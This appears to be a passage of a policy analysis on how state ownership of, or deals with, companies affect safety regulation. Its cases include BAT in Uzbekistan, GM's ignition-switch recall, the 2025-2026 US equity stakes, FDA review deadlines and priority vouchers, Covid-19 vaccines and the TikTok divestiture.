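Uzbekistan's experience suggests that state ownership is not the main obstacle to tobacco control, because health rules there were weakened during privatization. In 1994 the government let British American Tobacco (BAT) take over cigarette production as a monopoly, in a joint venture with the state. While the deal was pending, BAT learned that the country's chief sanitary doctor had issued Health Decree 30, which banned tobacco advertising and smoking in public places and introduced health warnings. Using the company's internal documents, Gilmore, Collin and McKee (2006) found in *British American Tobacco's erosion of health legislation in Uzbekistan* that BAT delayed completing its investment until a voluntary advertising code replaced the decree.

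London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *New study reveals how BAT lobbied to kill off groundbreaking tobacco legislation* (2006) reports that BAT had arguments against every part of the decree ready within 24 hours, and claimed that the decree would put foreign investment at risk. The sanitary doctor refused to back down, so the matter went to President Islam Karimov, and BAT got its amendments. The new rules limited the smoking ban to institutions dealing with health and children, and explicitly dropped colleges and universities. *Transnational tobacco company influence on tax policy during privatization*, by Gilmore, Collin and colleagues, reports that BAT also got the cigarette excise tax cut by about half.

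BAT accounted for more than a third of all foreign investment in Uzbekistan from 1992 to 2000. The government was afraid of losing that investment, which belongs under D in the enforcement condition. It gave way before the partnership began, so it cannot have been protecting dividends. The effect on smoking is less clear. Cigarette sales rose 50.5 percent between 1990 and 1996, but the Soviet Union had severe cigarette shortages in 1990, and four of those six years came before the deal or in the year it was made. The reported growth of 7 to 8 percent a year afterwards fits the school's account better, though the figure comes from a secretive state with poor statistics.

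Anna Gilmore and Martin McKee's broader 2005 comparison covered all 15 former Soviet republics. Between 1991 and 2000 cigarette production rose 96 percent in the republics where the multinationals invested and 11 percent in the others. Consumption in the region rose 40 percent, mostly in the republics that received investment. The companies presumably chose the markets with the best prospects, which would exaggerate the apparent effect of investment. *The effects of tobacco taxation and pricing on the prevalence of smoking*, a later study of 24 African countries, found no significant link between foreign investment and smoking, but it counted all foreign investment, most of which had nothing to do with tobacco.

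A state can also combine the disadvantages of both systems. In 2001 Laos turned its insolvent tobacco monopoly into a joint venture with the British company Imperial Brands. The Examination's *Smoking for the State* reports that the contract blocked increases in tobacco tax for 25 years and delivered millions of dollars to a relative of a former president. Imperial says it follows all applicable compliance standards. Laos owned part of the company and collected taxes from it, but had given up the power to raise those taxes, its best tool for reducing smoking.

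### Public and private plants under the same law

Cigarette makers are an extreme case, because their product kills people when used as intended. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compares public and private owners in more ordinary businesses, where both do the same job under the same American rules. It covers 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 large water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments, mostly cities and counties, owned about 11 percent of the power plants, 18 percent of the hospitals and 89 percent of the water utilities.

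| Type of violation | How much more common under public ownership |
|---|---|
| Any breach of clean-air rules by a power plant or hospital | 9% |
| Serious or persistent breach of clean-air rules | 20% |
| Water contamination or inadequate treatment | 14% |
| Failure to test water or report the results | 29% |

These estimates account for the facility's size, type and past violations, and for the county's income and racial makeup. The differences are modest in absolute terms. About 11 percent of the plants and hospitals broke some clean-air rule in a given year, so 9 percent more means roughly one extra facility in a hundred breaking a rule.

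The evidence on punishment is thinner. Regulators were about 20 percent less likely to fine a public power plant or hospital than a private one that had also broken the rules. They were also slightly less likely to impose any sanction on public plants and hospitals, or to take formal action against public water utilities, but neither difference was statistically significant.

Konisky and Teodoro explain the pattern by what each side stands to lose. A city that needs a new filter has to persuade voters or councilors to pay for it, whereas a private utility can usually recover the cost through its rates. A fine on the city falls on the same residents the regulator is trying to protect, and the regulator cannot close the town's only waterworks. Public bodies also have allies who can overrule the regulator. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the agency Selznick studied, lost in court over the Tellico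 Dam, which threatened an endangered fish, but Congress then exempted the dam.

The study has limits. Konisky and Teodoro no longer found significant differences in clean-air violations when they included every kind of facility, from incinerators to factories. Public hospitals and utilities may also take on harder jobs than private ones. An earlier analysis of drinking water concluded that ownership made little difference, although Konisky and Teodoro think its results are broadly consistent with theirs. Most importantly, these governments owned the whole facility and were not trying to make a profit. A passive holder of 5 or 10 percent in a listed company is in a different position, so the study is a better guide to nationalized firms than to the recent American stakes.

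### General Motors

General Motors is the closest American precedent for a large government stake in a company that sells a dangerous product. The US Treasury put about $50 billion into the company and owned 60.8 percent of it when it left bankruptcy in July 2009. The Treasury sold shares in 2010, reducing its stake to about a third, and sold the last of them in December 2013, at a total loss of roughly $10 billion. GM paid little tax in those years because of its past losses, but through its shares the Treasury initially bore about 61 percent of any lost profit.

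Two months after the government sold its last GM shares, the company began recalling cars with a faulty ignition switch. A knock or a heavy key ring could turn the switch out of the "run" position while the car was moving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. GM eventually recalled 2.6 million cars, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. The timing looked suspicious because the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had missed the defect throughout the period of government ownership.

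The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) first declined to investigate in November 2007, when the government owned no GM shares. One of its officials had proposed an inquiry into airbags that failed to open in the Chevrolet Cobalt and a similar car, citing 29 complaints and four fatal crashes. A review panel decided that the cars did not stand out from comparable models. Staff reconsidered in 2010, when the Treasury was GM's majority owner, and reached the same conclusion. The Transportation Department's inspector general later blamed poor data, weak training and careless analysis. NHTSA had a police report in its files that connected the ignition switch to the airbags.

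GM was also hiding information from the regulator. An engineer had approved a stronger switch in 2006 without changing the part number, which made the defect very hard to trace. A lawyer for the family of a woman killed in a Cobalt exposed the change in 2013. GM's recall committee first discussed the switch eight days after the Treasury sold its last shares, but an internal investigation attributed the delay to years of evasion and confusion at GM. Government ownership might have made the second refusal easier in 2010, but it cannot explain the first.

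In June 2011 a Chevrolet Volt, GM's plug-in hybrid, caught fire in a government test facility three weeks after a crash test. NHTSA did not tell the public until November, and Republicans in Congress accused it of protecting a company that the government partly owned. The agency's head denied this and said that engineers had needed the time to find the cause. NHTSA opened a formal investigation that month and closed it in January 2012 after finding no defect trend. GM agreed to strengthen the protection around the battery. Nobody was hurt, but the episode shows that government ownership can make an ordinary delay hard to defend, even when regulators behave properly.

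The rescue affected safety more directly through the bankruptcy. The sale that created the new GM left most claims from earlier crashes with the old company, which had little money. In 2016 an appeals court allowed some ignition-switch victims to sue the new company because GM had known about the defect and had not warned them before the sale. The government had financed and helped design that sale, so its part in weakening the victims' claims is easier to document than any favor NHTSA did for GM.

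### The American stakes of 2025 and 2026

Since 2025 the US government has bought shares in companies that were not failing, or taken shares in return for money it had already promised them. The largest of the early deals was with Intel in August 2025. The government received 433 million shares, or 9.9 percent of the company, for $8.9 billion, mostly grants that Intel had won but not yet received. It has no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

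In July 2025 the Defense Department became the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs the only large rare earth mine in the United States, with a stake of about 15 percent. It also guaranteed a minimum price for the company's main product and promised to buy magnets from a new factory for ten years. In the enforcement condition, the Pentagon's shares and price guarantee raise s, and its need for the magnets raises D. The need for magnets matters more, because the Pentagon has few other sources outside China. An inspector who found a serious leak at the mine would threaten a supply that the military had spent hundreds of millions of dollars to secure.

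DeHaven (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *Government by Deal, Corruption by Design* that such deals reward access to the White House. The main example is Vulcan Elements, a magnet startup that received a $670 million package about three months after an investment firm in which Donald Trump Jr. is a partner bought a stake in it. A Pentagon official told reporters that this was the only one of dozens of deals under consideration that a top presidential aide had initiated. The Pentagon says political connections play "absolutely no role" in its decisions, and Vulcan, Trump Jr. and the investment firm deny any link.

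DeHaven also describes a clash over ReElement, Vulcan's main supplier. Pentagon officials doubted that ReElement could expand its technology and considered withdrawing an $80 million loan offer, which put them at odds with the White House. Their doubts concerned commercial viability, not safety, but this is the sort of conflict to expect when technical staff doubt a company their superiors have publicly backed. By May 2026 the administration had also announced deals with USA Rare Earth, which MP Materials is suing over the alleged theft of magnet technology, and with nine quantum computing companies.

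The administration defends its equity stakes by arguing that taxpayers should get something for their money and that China's hold on rare earths is a military danger. The first argument also has support on the left, including from Senator Bernie Sanders, who backed the Intel stake for that reason. Neither argument covers what happens when another part of the government has to regulate the company.

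No published study appears to have measured safety at these companies before and after the government bought in, and most of the deals are too new for one. One of the closest cases is Trilogy Metals, a mining company with projects in northern Alaska. In October 2025 the government announced a 10 percent stake in the company on the same day that President Trump ordered approval of a 211-mile road to the area. The Biden administration had rejected the road in 2024 because of its effects on wildlife and on Native communities that live by hunting and fishing. A shareholder in Trilogy would want the road, but Trump's first administration had approved it in 2020 without a stake, so he would probably have approved it again anyway.

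When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, the US government received a golden share, a small holding that gives it control rather than money. It can veto plant closures and the transfer of jobs abroad, and it appoints one director. China's government holds similar shares in some internet companies. That September, US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after the commerce secretary objected. Shleifer and Vishny would predict this, since the politicians who control the decision want the jobs and the shareholders pay for them.

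On August 11, 2025, less than two months after the government received its golden share, an explosion at US Steel's Clairton coke works near Pittsburgh killed two workers. The golden share did not cause the explosion. The plant had fatal or serious explosions in 2009 and 2010, and the government's veto does not cover ordinary temporary shutdowns for safety. In November the president exempted coke plants from new limits on toxic emissions for two years. The exemption helped Clairton, but it also covered rivals' plants, in which the government had no share. The veto could matter more if Clairton became too dangerous to keep open, because closing it permanently would need the government's consent.

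### Keeping the owner away from the regulator

Article 5.3 of the WHO tobacco convention requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. Under guidelines adopted in 2008, governments should treat state-owned tobacco companies like any other, keep the officials who manage them out of health policy, and leave their executives out of delegations to treaty meetings. Countries that do not own a tobacco company should also not invest in one. The guidelines are not binding, and China and Japan have both sent representatives of their tobacco interests to the meetings.

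The rule's effect is hard to judge. Ethiopia signed the convention in 2004 but took about a decade to ratify it, and *Tobacco control and prevention efforts in Ethiopia* lists the state's ownership of the only cigarette maker among the reasons for the delay. The United States also signed in 2004 and has never ratified, although its government owns no cigarette company. Thailand's experience is more encouraging. It excluded the state company from the policy committee and adopted strict rules that hurt the company, but it also had a determined anti-smoking movement.

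Governments have made similar separations in other industries, often after a failure. In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010 and killed 11 people, the Interior Department broke up the agency that had collected oil royalties and inspected the rigs. China followed the same principle in the 2001 change that Jia and Nie studied, which put mine inspectors back under Beijing.

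Intel's agreement makes the government's shares passive, so officials can't use their votes to run the company. This protects the other shareholders from political demands, but it doesn't stop an official in another agency from overlooking a violation because the government owns a tenth of the firm. To prevent that, the regulator needs its own budget and leadership, and a duty to publish any contact with the officials who manage the shares.

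Even then, the separation can fail because both sides may answer to the same leader. Uzbekistan's chief sanitary doctor did not work for the officials who were negotiating with BAT, and he refused to change his decree. The company took the matter to the president, who wanted the investment. Trump personally holds US Steel's golden share while he is in office, so the federal safety inspectors who visit Clairton ultimately answer to the man who can veto its closure.

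## Faster approval in exchange for concessions: drug companies and the FDA

Most of the deals described so far changed what a government stood to lose from a safety decision. Drug companies have bargained over the decision itself, or at least over how long it takes. A company cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the FDA accepts that it is safe and effective. Each month of waiting means lost sales for the company and may keep a treatment from patients. Since 1992 companies have paid the agency fees in return for review deadlines. In 2025 the FDA began offering some companies much faster reviews, in several cases on the day they agreed to cut their prices.

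### Fees in return for deadlines

Before 1992 the FDA had no time limit for reviewing new drugs, and companies and patient groups complained that it took too long. Under the 1992 Prescription Drug User Fee Act, companies pay a fee with each application, and the agency spends the money on reviewers. In return it aims to finish nine in ten reviews by a deadline. The deadline is six months for "priority" drugs, which are expected to be a significant improvement on existing treatments. For other drugs it was twelve months until 1997, when it was cut to ten. Congress must renew the fees every five years, and when it does, it considers whether the FDA has met its deadlines. In 2008 the fees paid for about half of the $680 million that the agency spent on reviewing new drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

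This bargain was milder than the others because the companies were not escaping a ban or a prosecution. The application fee is due whatever the FDA decides and does not rise with the drug's sales, so s, the state's share of the cost of a refusal, hardly changes. But a missed deadline is visible at once and can lead to the agency losing staff, while a side effect that a reviewer overlooked may take years to appear. A deadline can also cut short the search for side effects, so officials know of less harm (H) when they decide.

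### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The deadlines clearly changed when approvals came. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) covers 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was eight times as likely to be approved in its sixth month as in its fourth. By the eighth month, the chance had fallen nearly twelvefold. Approvals of priority drugs submitted before the deadlines existed show no such peak.

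The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who co-wrote the definition of capture used earlier, had already studied whether these last-minute approvals were more dangerous. In a 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at any other time under the same law. They checked whether companies later withdrew each drug for safety reasons or stopped selling it in some form, such as a particular tablet, and whether the FDA later gave it a boxed warning, the agency's strongest.

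The results are odds ratios. The odds of a problem are the number of drugs that had it divided by the number that did not, so a ratio of 5.5 means the odds were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved near the deadline. The 2011 study repeated the comparison with 337 drugs.

| After approval | Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn | Carpenter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 6.9 |
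| New boxed warning | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| A form of the drug discontinued | 3.3 | 1.5 (not significant) |

These estimates are imprecise because few drugs fail so badly. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 2008 withdrawal figure ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

The FDA attacked the study at once. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, the agency said it could not reproduce the numbers, and a deputy director, Douglas Throckmorton, objected that the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline. Agency economists led by Clark Nardinelli then published a letter listing errors in the data. Carpenter admitted omitting four or five boxed warnings but said the FDA had missed many itself, and he released the raw data with a 151-page memo. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, in the corrected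 data, 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline had a severe safety problem, against 5 percent of 226 others. The original figures were 14 percent of 97 drugs and 3 percent of 216.

The pattern remained after the correction, but it was weaker. The simple odds ratio for any severe problem fell from a little over 5 to a little over 3. The corrected percentages amount to about 13 drugs with severe problems in one group and 11 in the other, so reclassifying three or four of them would change the result again.

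A harder objection is that reviewers may take longest over drugs that already worry them, so the drugs that reach the deadline would do worse later even if nobody had rushed. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the drug's priority status and how many similar drugs existed. They also compared the deadline drugs with drugs approved at the same stage of review before 1992 and got similar results. They concede that nothing can rule out hidden differences between the groups.

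*Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith, Nardinelli and colleagues, found no significant difference in the rate of boxed warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. This does not contradict Carpenter. Deadlines may have moved approvals of difficult drugs into the last two months before the deadline without making any of the drugs more dangerous. Or they may have made the rushed approvals less safe while the extra staff paid for by the fees made the others safer. Either would leave the overall rate of warnings about the same.

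There is some evidence that the rush itself did harm. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff complained that they had too little time at the end of a review and hurried the label that tells doctors about a drug's risks. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to go before a committee of outside advisers. If the last weeks are the problem, the FDA could fix much of it by letting reviewers run late when they have doubts. In 2008 it relaxed its rules on meeting the deadlines.

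According to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*, the painkiller Vioxx was among the last-minute approvals. Its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Janet Woodcock, then the FDA's drug chief, replied that the agency would not approve a drug that was not ready and could always refuse approval.

### What the extra speed was worth

Deadlines can also save lives, because patients get good drugs sooner. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) used drug sales, review times and withdrawals to estimate that faster approval saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while at most about 56,000 were lost to unsafe drugs. It also estimated that drug companies gained $7 billion to $11 billion.

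The 56,000 figure is deliberately pessimistic because it attributes every safety withdrawal among the drugs studied to the law and assumes that no patient benefited from any of them. But it leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale, such as the diabetes drug Avandia, which received a strict new warning over heart risks in 2007. The gains are also estimated indirectly. Philipson and colleagues converted an economic value based on sales into years of life, rather than counting patients who lived longer.

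Carpenter's and Philipson's findings are compatible, though they are often set against each other. A law can save lives overall while its deadlines make some approvals worse, and Carpenter and colleagues say the net benefit may have been positive. Philipson and colleagues evaluated the fees and the deadlines together. If most of the extra speed came from hiring more reviewers, the FDA could have kept most of the benefit with less strict deadlines.

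### Price cuts under threat of tariffs

On July 31, 2025, President Trump wrote to 17 large drug companies, demanding that they match the lower prices they charged in other rich countries. He gave them 60 days and threatened to use "every tool in our arsenal" if they refused. On September 25 he announced a 100 percent tariff on imported branded drugs starting October 1, but exempted companies building factories in the United States.

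On September 30, Pfizer agreed to charge Medicaid prices in line with those abroad, launch new drugs at similar prices in all rich countries, and sell many of its drugs at a discount through a government website called TrumpRx. It also promised to invest another $70 billion in the United States. In return it got three years without the threatened tariffs. Its shares rose about 7 percent that day, so investors apparently thought the deal would cost the company less than the tariffs. By mid-January 2026, 16 of the 17 companies had signed agreements, but the parties kept the full terms confidential.

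The tariff threat looks like rent extraction, except that the officials wanted lower prices for patients instead of money for their campaigns. The threat was unrelated to drug safety, so dropping it exposed nobody to a dangerous product. Cheaper drugs may even improve health, since people who cannot afford a prescription often go without it. Safety is in question because some of the companies also received something from the FDA.

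### The commissioner's voucher

In June 2025 Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, promising companies a decision on a particular drug in one to two months instead of the usual ten to twelve. The drug had to serve a national priority, such as answering a health crisis or bringing manufacturing to the United States. In October, about two weeks after Pfizer's deal, the FDA added affordability to the criteria (Public Citizen, *The Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Pilot Program*, 2026). Makary had first presented the voucher as a pilot for no more than five drugs, but by May 2026 the FDA had chosen 22.

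The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI, 2026), a consumer group, reported that 10 of the 22 vouchers in the FDA's expedited drug program went to companies with White House pricing deals. Five of those came on the day the White House announced the company's deal. Merck Serono received one on October 16, Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk one each on November 6, and Merck two on December 19. The other five went to Sanofi, Boehringer Ingelheim, GSK and Johnson & Johnson, which signed their deals three to nine weeks later. *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns* (Perrone, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes FDA staff scrambling to vet the Lilly and Novo Nordisk vouchers in time for Trump's news conference.

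The count does not prove favoritism. The 17 companies are among the largest in the world and file many of the applications, so they would receive many vouchers under any system. Pfizer and AstraZeneca, the first two to sign, received none of the 22. The timing and the lack of stated reasons are stronger evidence. CSPI searched the FDA's press releases and podcasts and could not determine why the agency chose 13 of the drugs.

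### Who decides, and whether they may

The FDA states in *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* that its scientists write their own recommendation, a council of senior officials discusses it, and the division that normally handles such products decides. But several people familiar with the process told the Associated Press that senior leaders under Vinay Prasad, the FDA's top medical officer, voted on approval and that the scientists who had reviewed the data had no vote.

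The FDA published the council's rules in January 2026, after it had chosen 18 of the drugs and approved one. Under these rules the commissioner chairs the council and takes part in choosing drugs but does not vote on approvals. CSPI expected the commissioner to have heavy influence anyway, because many members report to that office. According to a February briefing slide quoted by Public Citizen, "the management chain may override" under existing procedures.

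Reviewers' most specific complaints were about Lilly's obesity pill. The FDA normally takes 60 days to check that an application is complete before the review starts. Lilly asked for one week, and they settled on two. One person involved told the Associated Press that important data on the drug's chemistry appeared to be missing. When reviewers raised the gaps, a senior official said it was fine to overlook the regulations if the science was sound. A health department spokesman declined to discuss Lilly's review but said that reviewers could "adjust timelines as needed".

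Reviews of other drugs may have suffered too. A fifth of the FDA drug center's staff had left within a year, and CSPI cites a news report that the dermatology division had to work exclusively on one voucher drug. Counts of voucher approvals would not reflect any delay for patients waiting for that division's other drugs.

Congress created the FDA's other fast-track programs, but no law mentions the voucher. The agency relies on its general authority to review drugs and did not go through the usual public rule-making before it began. Doubts about the program's legal basis reached the top of the agency. Several people told the Associated Press that George Tidmarsh, then the FDA's drug director, declined to sign approvals under the program, and that the principal deputy commissioner, Sara Brenner, declined the role after looking into the law. An official who worked under Prasad then took it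 on. Reuters' *Some drugmakers quietly concerned about legal risk with speedy FDA review program* (2026) reported that some large companies were holding back because a later administration or a court might question an approval.

The government defended the voucher by saying that it changed only the speed of the review. The FDA says voucher drugs must meet the same legal standards as any others. Dan Troy, the agency's chief lawyer under President George W. Bush, thinks the law gives the commissioner broad discretion to reorganize reviews. Makary argued that the agency had to try new methods, according to Axios' *FDA chief's bid to speed drug reviews hits turbulence* (2026).

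Fast reviews can also be done well. The FDA's cancer office already has a program for studying trial results as they arrive, and at least two of the voucher drugs were in it. Richard Pazdur, who ran the office for years and was briefly the FDA's drug chief, criticized the voucher for setting a time limit without working out which steps the agency could speed up (Bloomberg Law, *Former FDA drug chief warns about focus on speed in voucher plan*).

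### Approvals, delays and a refusal

The FDA's list had nine approvals by the end of July 2026.

| Approved | Drug and company | Use | Days after voucher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec. 9, 2025 | Augmentin XR (US Antibiotics) | Bacterial infections | 54 |
| Feb. 26, 2026 | Hernexeos (Boehringer Ingelheim) | Lung cancer | 112 |
| Mar. 5 | Tecvayli with daratumumab (Johnson & Johnson) | Multiple myeloma, a blood cancer | 80 |
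| Mar. 19 | Wegovy, higher dose (Novo Nordisk) | Obesity | 133 |
| Apr. 1 | Foundayo (Eli Lilly) | Obesity | 146 |
| Apr. 23 | Otarmeni (Regeneron) | Genetic hearing loss | 189 |
| May 8 | Bizengri (Partner Therapeutics) | Bile duct cancer | 3 |
| July 1 | Casgevy for young children (Vertex) | Sickle cell disease | 237 |
| July 17 | Lipfendra (Merck) | High cholesterol | 210 |

The last column does not show how long each review took, because a company may wait up to two years after receiving a voucher to file its application, and Bizengri's review was almost over when its voucher arrived. According to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026), the FDA had approved 12 of the 22 by November 12, and several approvals had come at least eight months sooner than they otherwise would have.

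Reviewers did slow some drugs down, and by mid-January the FDA had pushed back decisions on four, according to internal documents seen by Reuters (2026). One was bitopertin, Disc Medicine's treatment for a blood disorder that makes sunlight painful. Reviewers questioned whether the trials had measured its benefit properly and whether people might abuse it, and the FDA later refused to approve it. Another was Tzield, a diabetes drug that Sanofi already sold for some patients and wanted to offer to others. The FDA delayed that decision after a death it judged to be related to the treatment, and it was also examining reports of a seizure and a blood clot.

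In May 2026, news outlets reported that Sanofi had asked to withdraw Tzield from the voucher program because a political appointee, Tracy Beth Høeg, had interfered in the review. Høeg's successor as acting drug director wrote in a memo that Høeg had repeatedly intervened and overruled career staff, and the trade publication BioCentury reported that Høeg had blocked approval. Sanofi had signed a pricing deal in December, but the deal did not guarantee a favorable decision. Political control over individual reviews can delay useful drugs as well as speed up dangerous ones.

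Makary left in May, and the FDA has awarded no vouchers since. In November Reuters reported that the agency had shelved the program, but the health department denies this. McGovern reports that career scientists are again setting the timetable for the nine drugs still waiting. The two most recent approvals, Lipfendra and a pancreatic cancer drug, did not go through the council. Liu (2026) reports in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the agency also seems to have stopped publishing its letters rejecting drugs. Those letters would help outsiders see whether the agency treats companies with deals differently.

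### Why the safety record cannot settle the question yet

No published finding appears to link a harm to a shortened voucher review. In November 2026 the FDA warned of a rare eye condition in users of GLP-1 drugs, which include Wegovy and Foundayo, according to RAPS's *This Week*. But the risk is shared by the whole class, and semaglutide, the active ingredient in Wegovy, has been on the market since 2017, so the warning is weak evidence about how the FDA reviewed a higher dose in 2026.

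Twelve approvals are too few to show much. If the true rate of severe problems were 15 percent, as among Carpenter's deadline drugs, a group of 12 drugs would have no severe problems about one time in seven. At 5 percent, the rate for his other drugs, it would have none about half the time, so a clean record would only weakly favor the lower rate. Carpenter's rates also come from entirely new drugs, while six of the nine approvals in the table were for new uses, doses or versions of medicines already on sale, which are usually less risky.

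The other obstacle is that safety problems can take years to appear. Karen Lasser and colleagues (2002) found that half of all new boxed warnings and similar label changes came more than seven years after a drug went on sale. Critics of the voucher therefore rely on older evidence. A 2017 study in the *BMJ* found that drugs from the FDA's earlier fast-track programs had 38 percent more safety-related label changes than other drugs. Those programs favor drugs for serious diseases, which companies often test on fewer patients, so speed may explain only part of the difference. The earlier programs also did not aim to complete reviews in one month.

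### Covid-19 vaccines

The government had far more at stake in the Covid-19 vaccines than in any of the voucher drugs. Through Operation Warp Speed, run jointly by the health and defense departments, the government had committed about $2.5 billion to Moderna and $1.5 billion to Johnson & Johnson by August 2020, for development and doses. It paid nothing toward Pfizer's research but ordered 100 million doses for $1.95 billion. A federal declaration also protected the makers from nearly all lawsuits. In the enforcement condition, s was high because the state was paying, and D was very large because the country had no other quick way out of the pandemic. Trump also wanted a vaccine before the election on November 3.

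The FDA nevertheless decided to require a median of at least two months of follow-up after the last dose, meaning that at least half of the people in a trial had to be watched for that long. Most harmful reactions to vaccines appear within about six weeks. The White House held up the guidance for two weeks. On October 6 the FDA put the requirement in a briefing for its outside advisers, and the White House cleared the guidance that day. Trump called the requirement a "political hit job".

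Under the rule, no vaccine could be authorized before the election. It probably delayed Pfizer by less than two weeks, since the company announced its main results on November 9 and applied on November 20, once it had the safety data. The FDA authorized the vaccine on December 11. The delay mattered because more than a thousand Americans were dying of Covid-19 each day, though Pfizer had few doses ready.

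On April 13, 2021, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended pausing use of the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine. After almost seven million doses, six women had developed a rare and dangerous kind of blood clot, and one had died. The agencies lifted the pause ten days later and added a warning. In May 2022, after confirming 60 cases and nine deaths, the FDA restricted the vaccine to adults who could not or would not take a different one.

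The pause was an easier decision than the follow-up rule. Pfizer and Moderna were supplying more than 95 percent of the shots, so D was small for Johnson & Johnson's vaccine by itself. In October 2020, by contrast, the government had no authorized vaccine, so D cannot explain why the FDA held to the follow-up rule.

Part of the explanation is that different people made the decisions. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's vaccine center, helped start Operation Warp Speed but left in its first weeks to return to regulating. In August 2020 he said he would resign if the administration forced through an ineffective vaccine. The FDA also published its standard before it saw the results, and its advisers discussed them in a public broadcast, so people would have noticed if the agency had lowered the standard. The government had agreed to pay Pfizer for doses only if the FDA authorized them, so refusing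 would not have wasted that money. Doctors and hospitals, as well as the manufacturer, reported clots to the government.

As a buyer, the government also had reason to be cautious, since a vaccine that half the country refused would have been a poor purchase. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans willing to take a vaccine had fallen from 72 percent in May 2020 to 51 percent in September. The companies also worried that people would refuse their vaccines, and on September 8 nine of them, including Pfizer, publicly promised not to seek approval until large trials had shown that the vaccines were safe and effective.

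These conditions did not always hold, even at the FDA in 2020. In March the agency authorized the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for Covid-19 patients on little evidence, after Trump had promoted it, and withdrew the authorization in June. In August Stephen Hahn, then the commissioner, overstated the benefits of plasma from recovered patients at a White House event announcing its authorization, and apologized the next day. The FDA held no public advisory meeting before either decision. On December 11, according to the Washington Post, the White House chief of staff told Hahn to authorize Pfizer's vaccine that day or resign. Hahn disputed this account. The FDA's advisers had endorsed the vaccine the day before, so the threat, if he made it, could have affected little beyond the timing of the authorization.

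Marks ran the vaccine center until March 2025, when he resigned under pressure from the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Vinay Prasad became the next permanent head and later led the voucher committee.

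## Giving the government a say over the product: social media

Unlike a drug company, a social media company doesn't need the government's permission to launch its product, so a government that dislikes one usually acts when the service already has millions of users, by threatening a ban, a slower connection or a prosecution. The company can respond by selling part of itself to owners the government trusts, moving its users' data, or changing which posts it takes down. These concessions cost the treasury nothing and can give officials influence over what people read.

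### What counts as safety on a platform

The usual measure is prevalence, the share of all content views that are of posts breaking the platform's rules. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, estimates it by sampling views and having reviewers label what people saw. A prevalence of 0.07 percent means 7 views in every 10,000. This is more informative than a count of removed posts, which rises both when abuse spreads and when the company looks harder for it. But prevalence depends on the rules, so if a company starts to permit an insult it used to ban, prevalence falls even when people see just as many insults.

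Child protection needs other metrics, such as how often adults solicit minors. Data security is the hardest to observe, because users can't tell who has read a file on a remote server.

Governments may also count damage to themselves, such as criticism of their leaders, as harm (H in the enforcement condition). A platform that deletes the criticism will look safer by the government's definition, but its users will know less about the people who govern them. So a rise in removals is evidence of safety only if the deleted posts threatened people rather than officials' reputations.

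### TikTok: from a ban to a joint venture

President Trump first tried to ban TikTok in 2020, but courts stopped him. In August 2022 its Chinese owner, ByteDance, offered the US government a draft agreement as part of a plan called Project Texas. Oracle, an American software company, would store American users' data and inspect the app's code. US officials would approve the directors in charge of security, and could shut the app down if TikTok broke the terms. This was a clear attempt at co-optation, but the Justice Department turned it down because it doubted that anyone could check ByteDance's compliance. Oracle had estimated that reviewing TikTok's two billion lines of code would take three years.

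Congress then passed a law in April 2024 that required app stores and hosting companies to drop TikTok if ByteDance did not sell the American business by January 19, 2025. Officials feared that Chinese intelligence agencies could reach Americans' data and that China could use the recommendation algorithm to meddle in the United States, as Fortune (2026) explains. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously, based only on the danger to data.

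Trump, who had come to like TikTok by the time he returned to office, postponed enforcement five times. The law allowed only one extension of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was well advanced. Either the app was less dangerous than the government had told the Supreme Court, or Americans remained exposed to the danger for another year while officials negotiated.

The sale closed in January 2026. According to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026), the new American company will license the algorithm from ByteDance and be responsible for data protection, moderation and the security of the algorithm and software. The company's ownership is as follows.

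| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| Oracle | 15% |
| Silver Lake, an American private equity firm | 15% |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm | 15% |
| Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors | Nearly a third |
| ByteDance | Just under 20% |
| Other new investors | The rest |

ByteDance has one of seven board seats and still handles the revenue, part of which it shares with the new company, according to BGR's *TikTok Sale Details Emerge*. In a memo quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2025), TikTok's chief executive promised to retrain the algorithm on American data so that the feed would be "free from outside manipulation".

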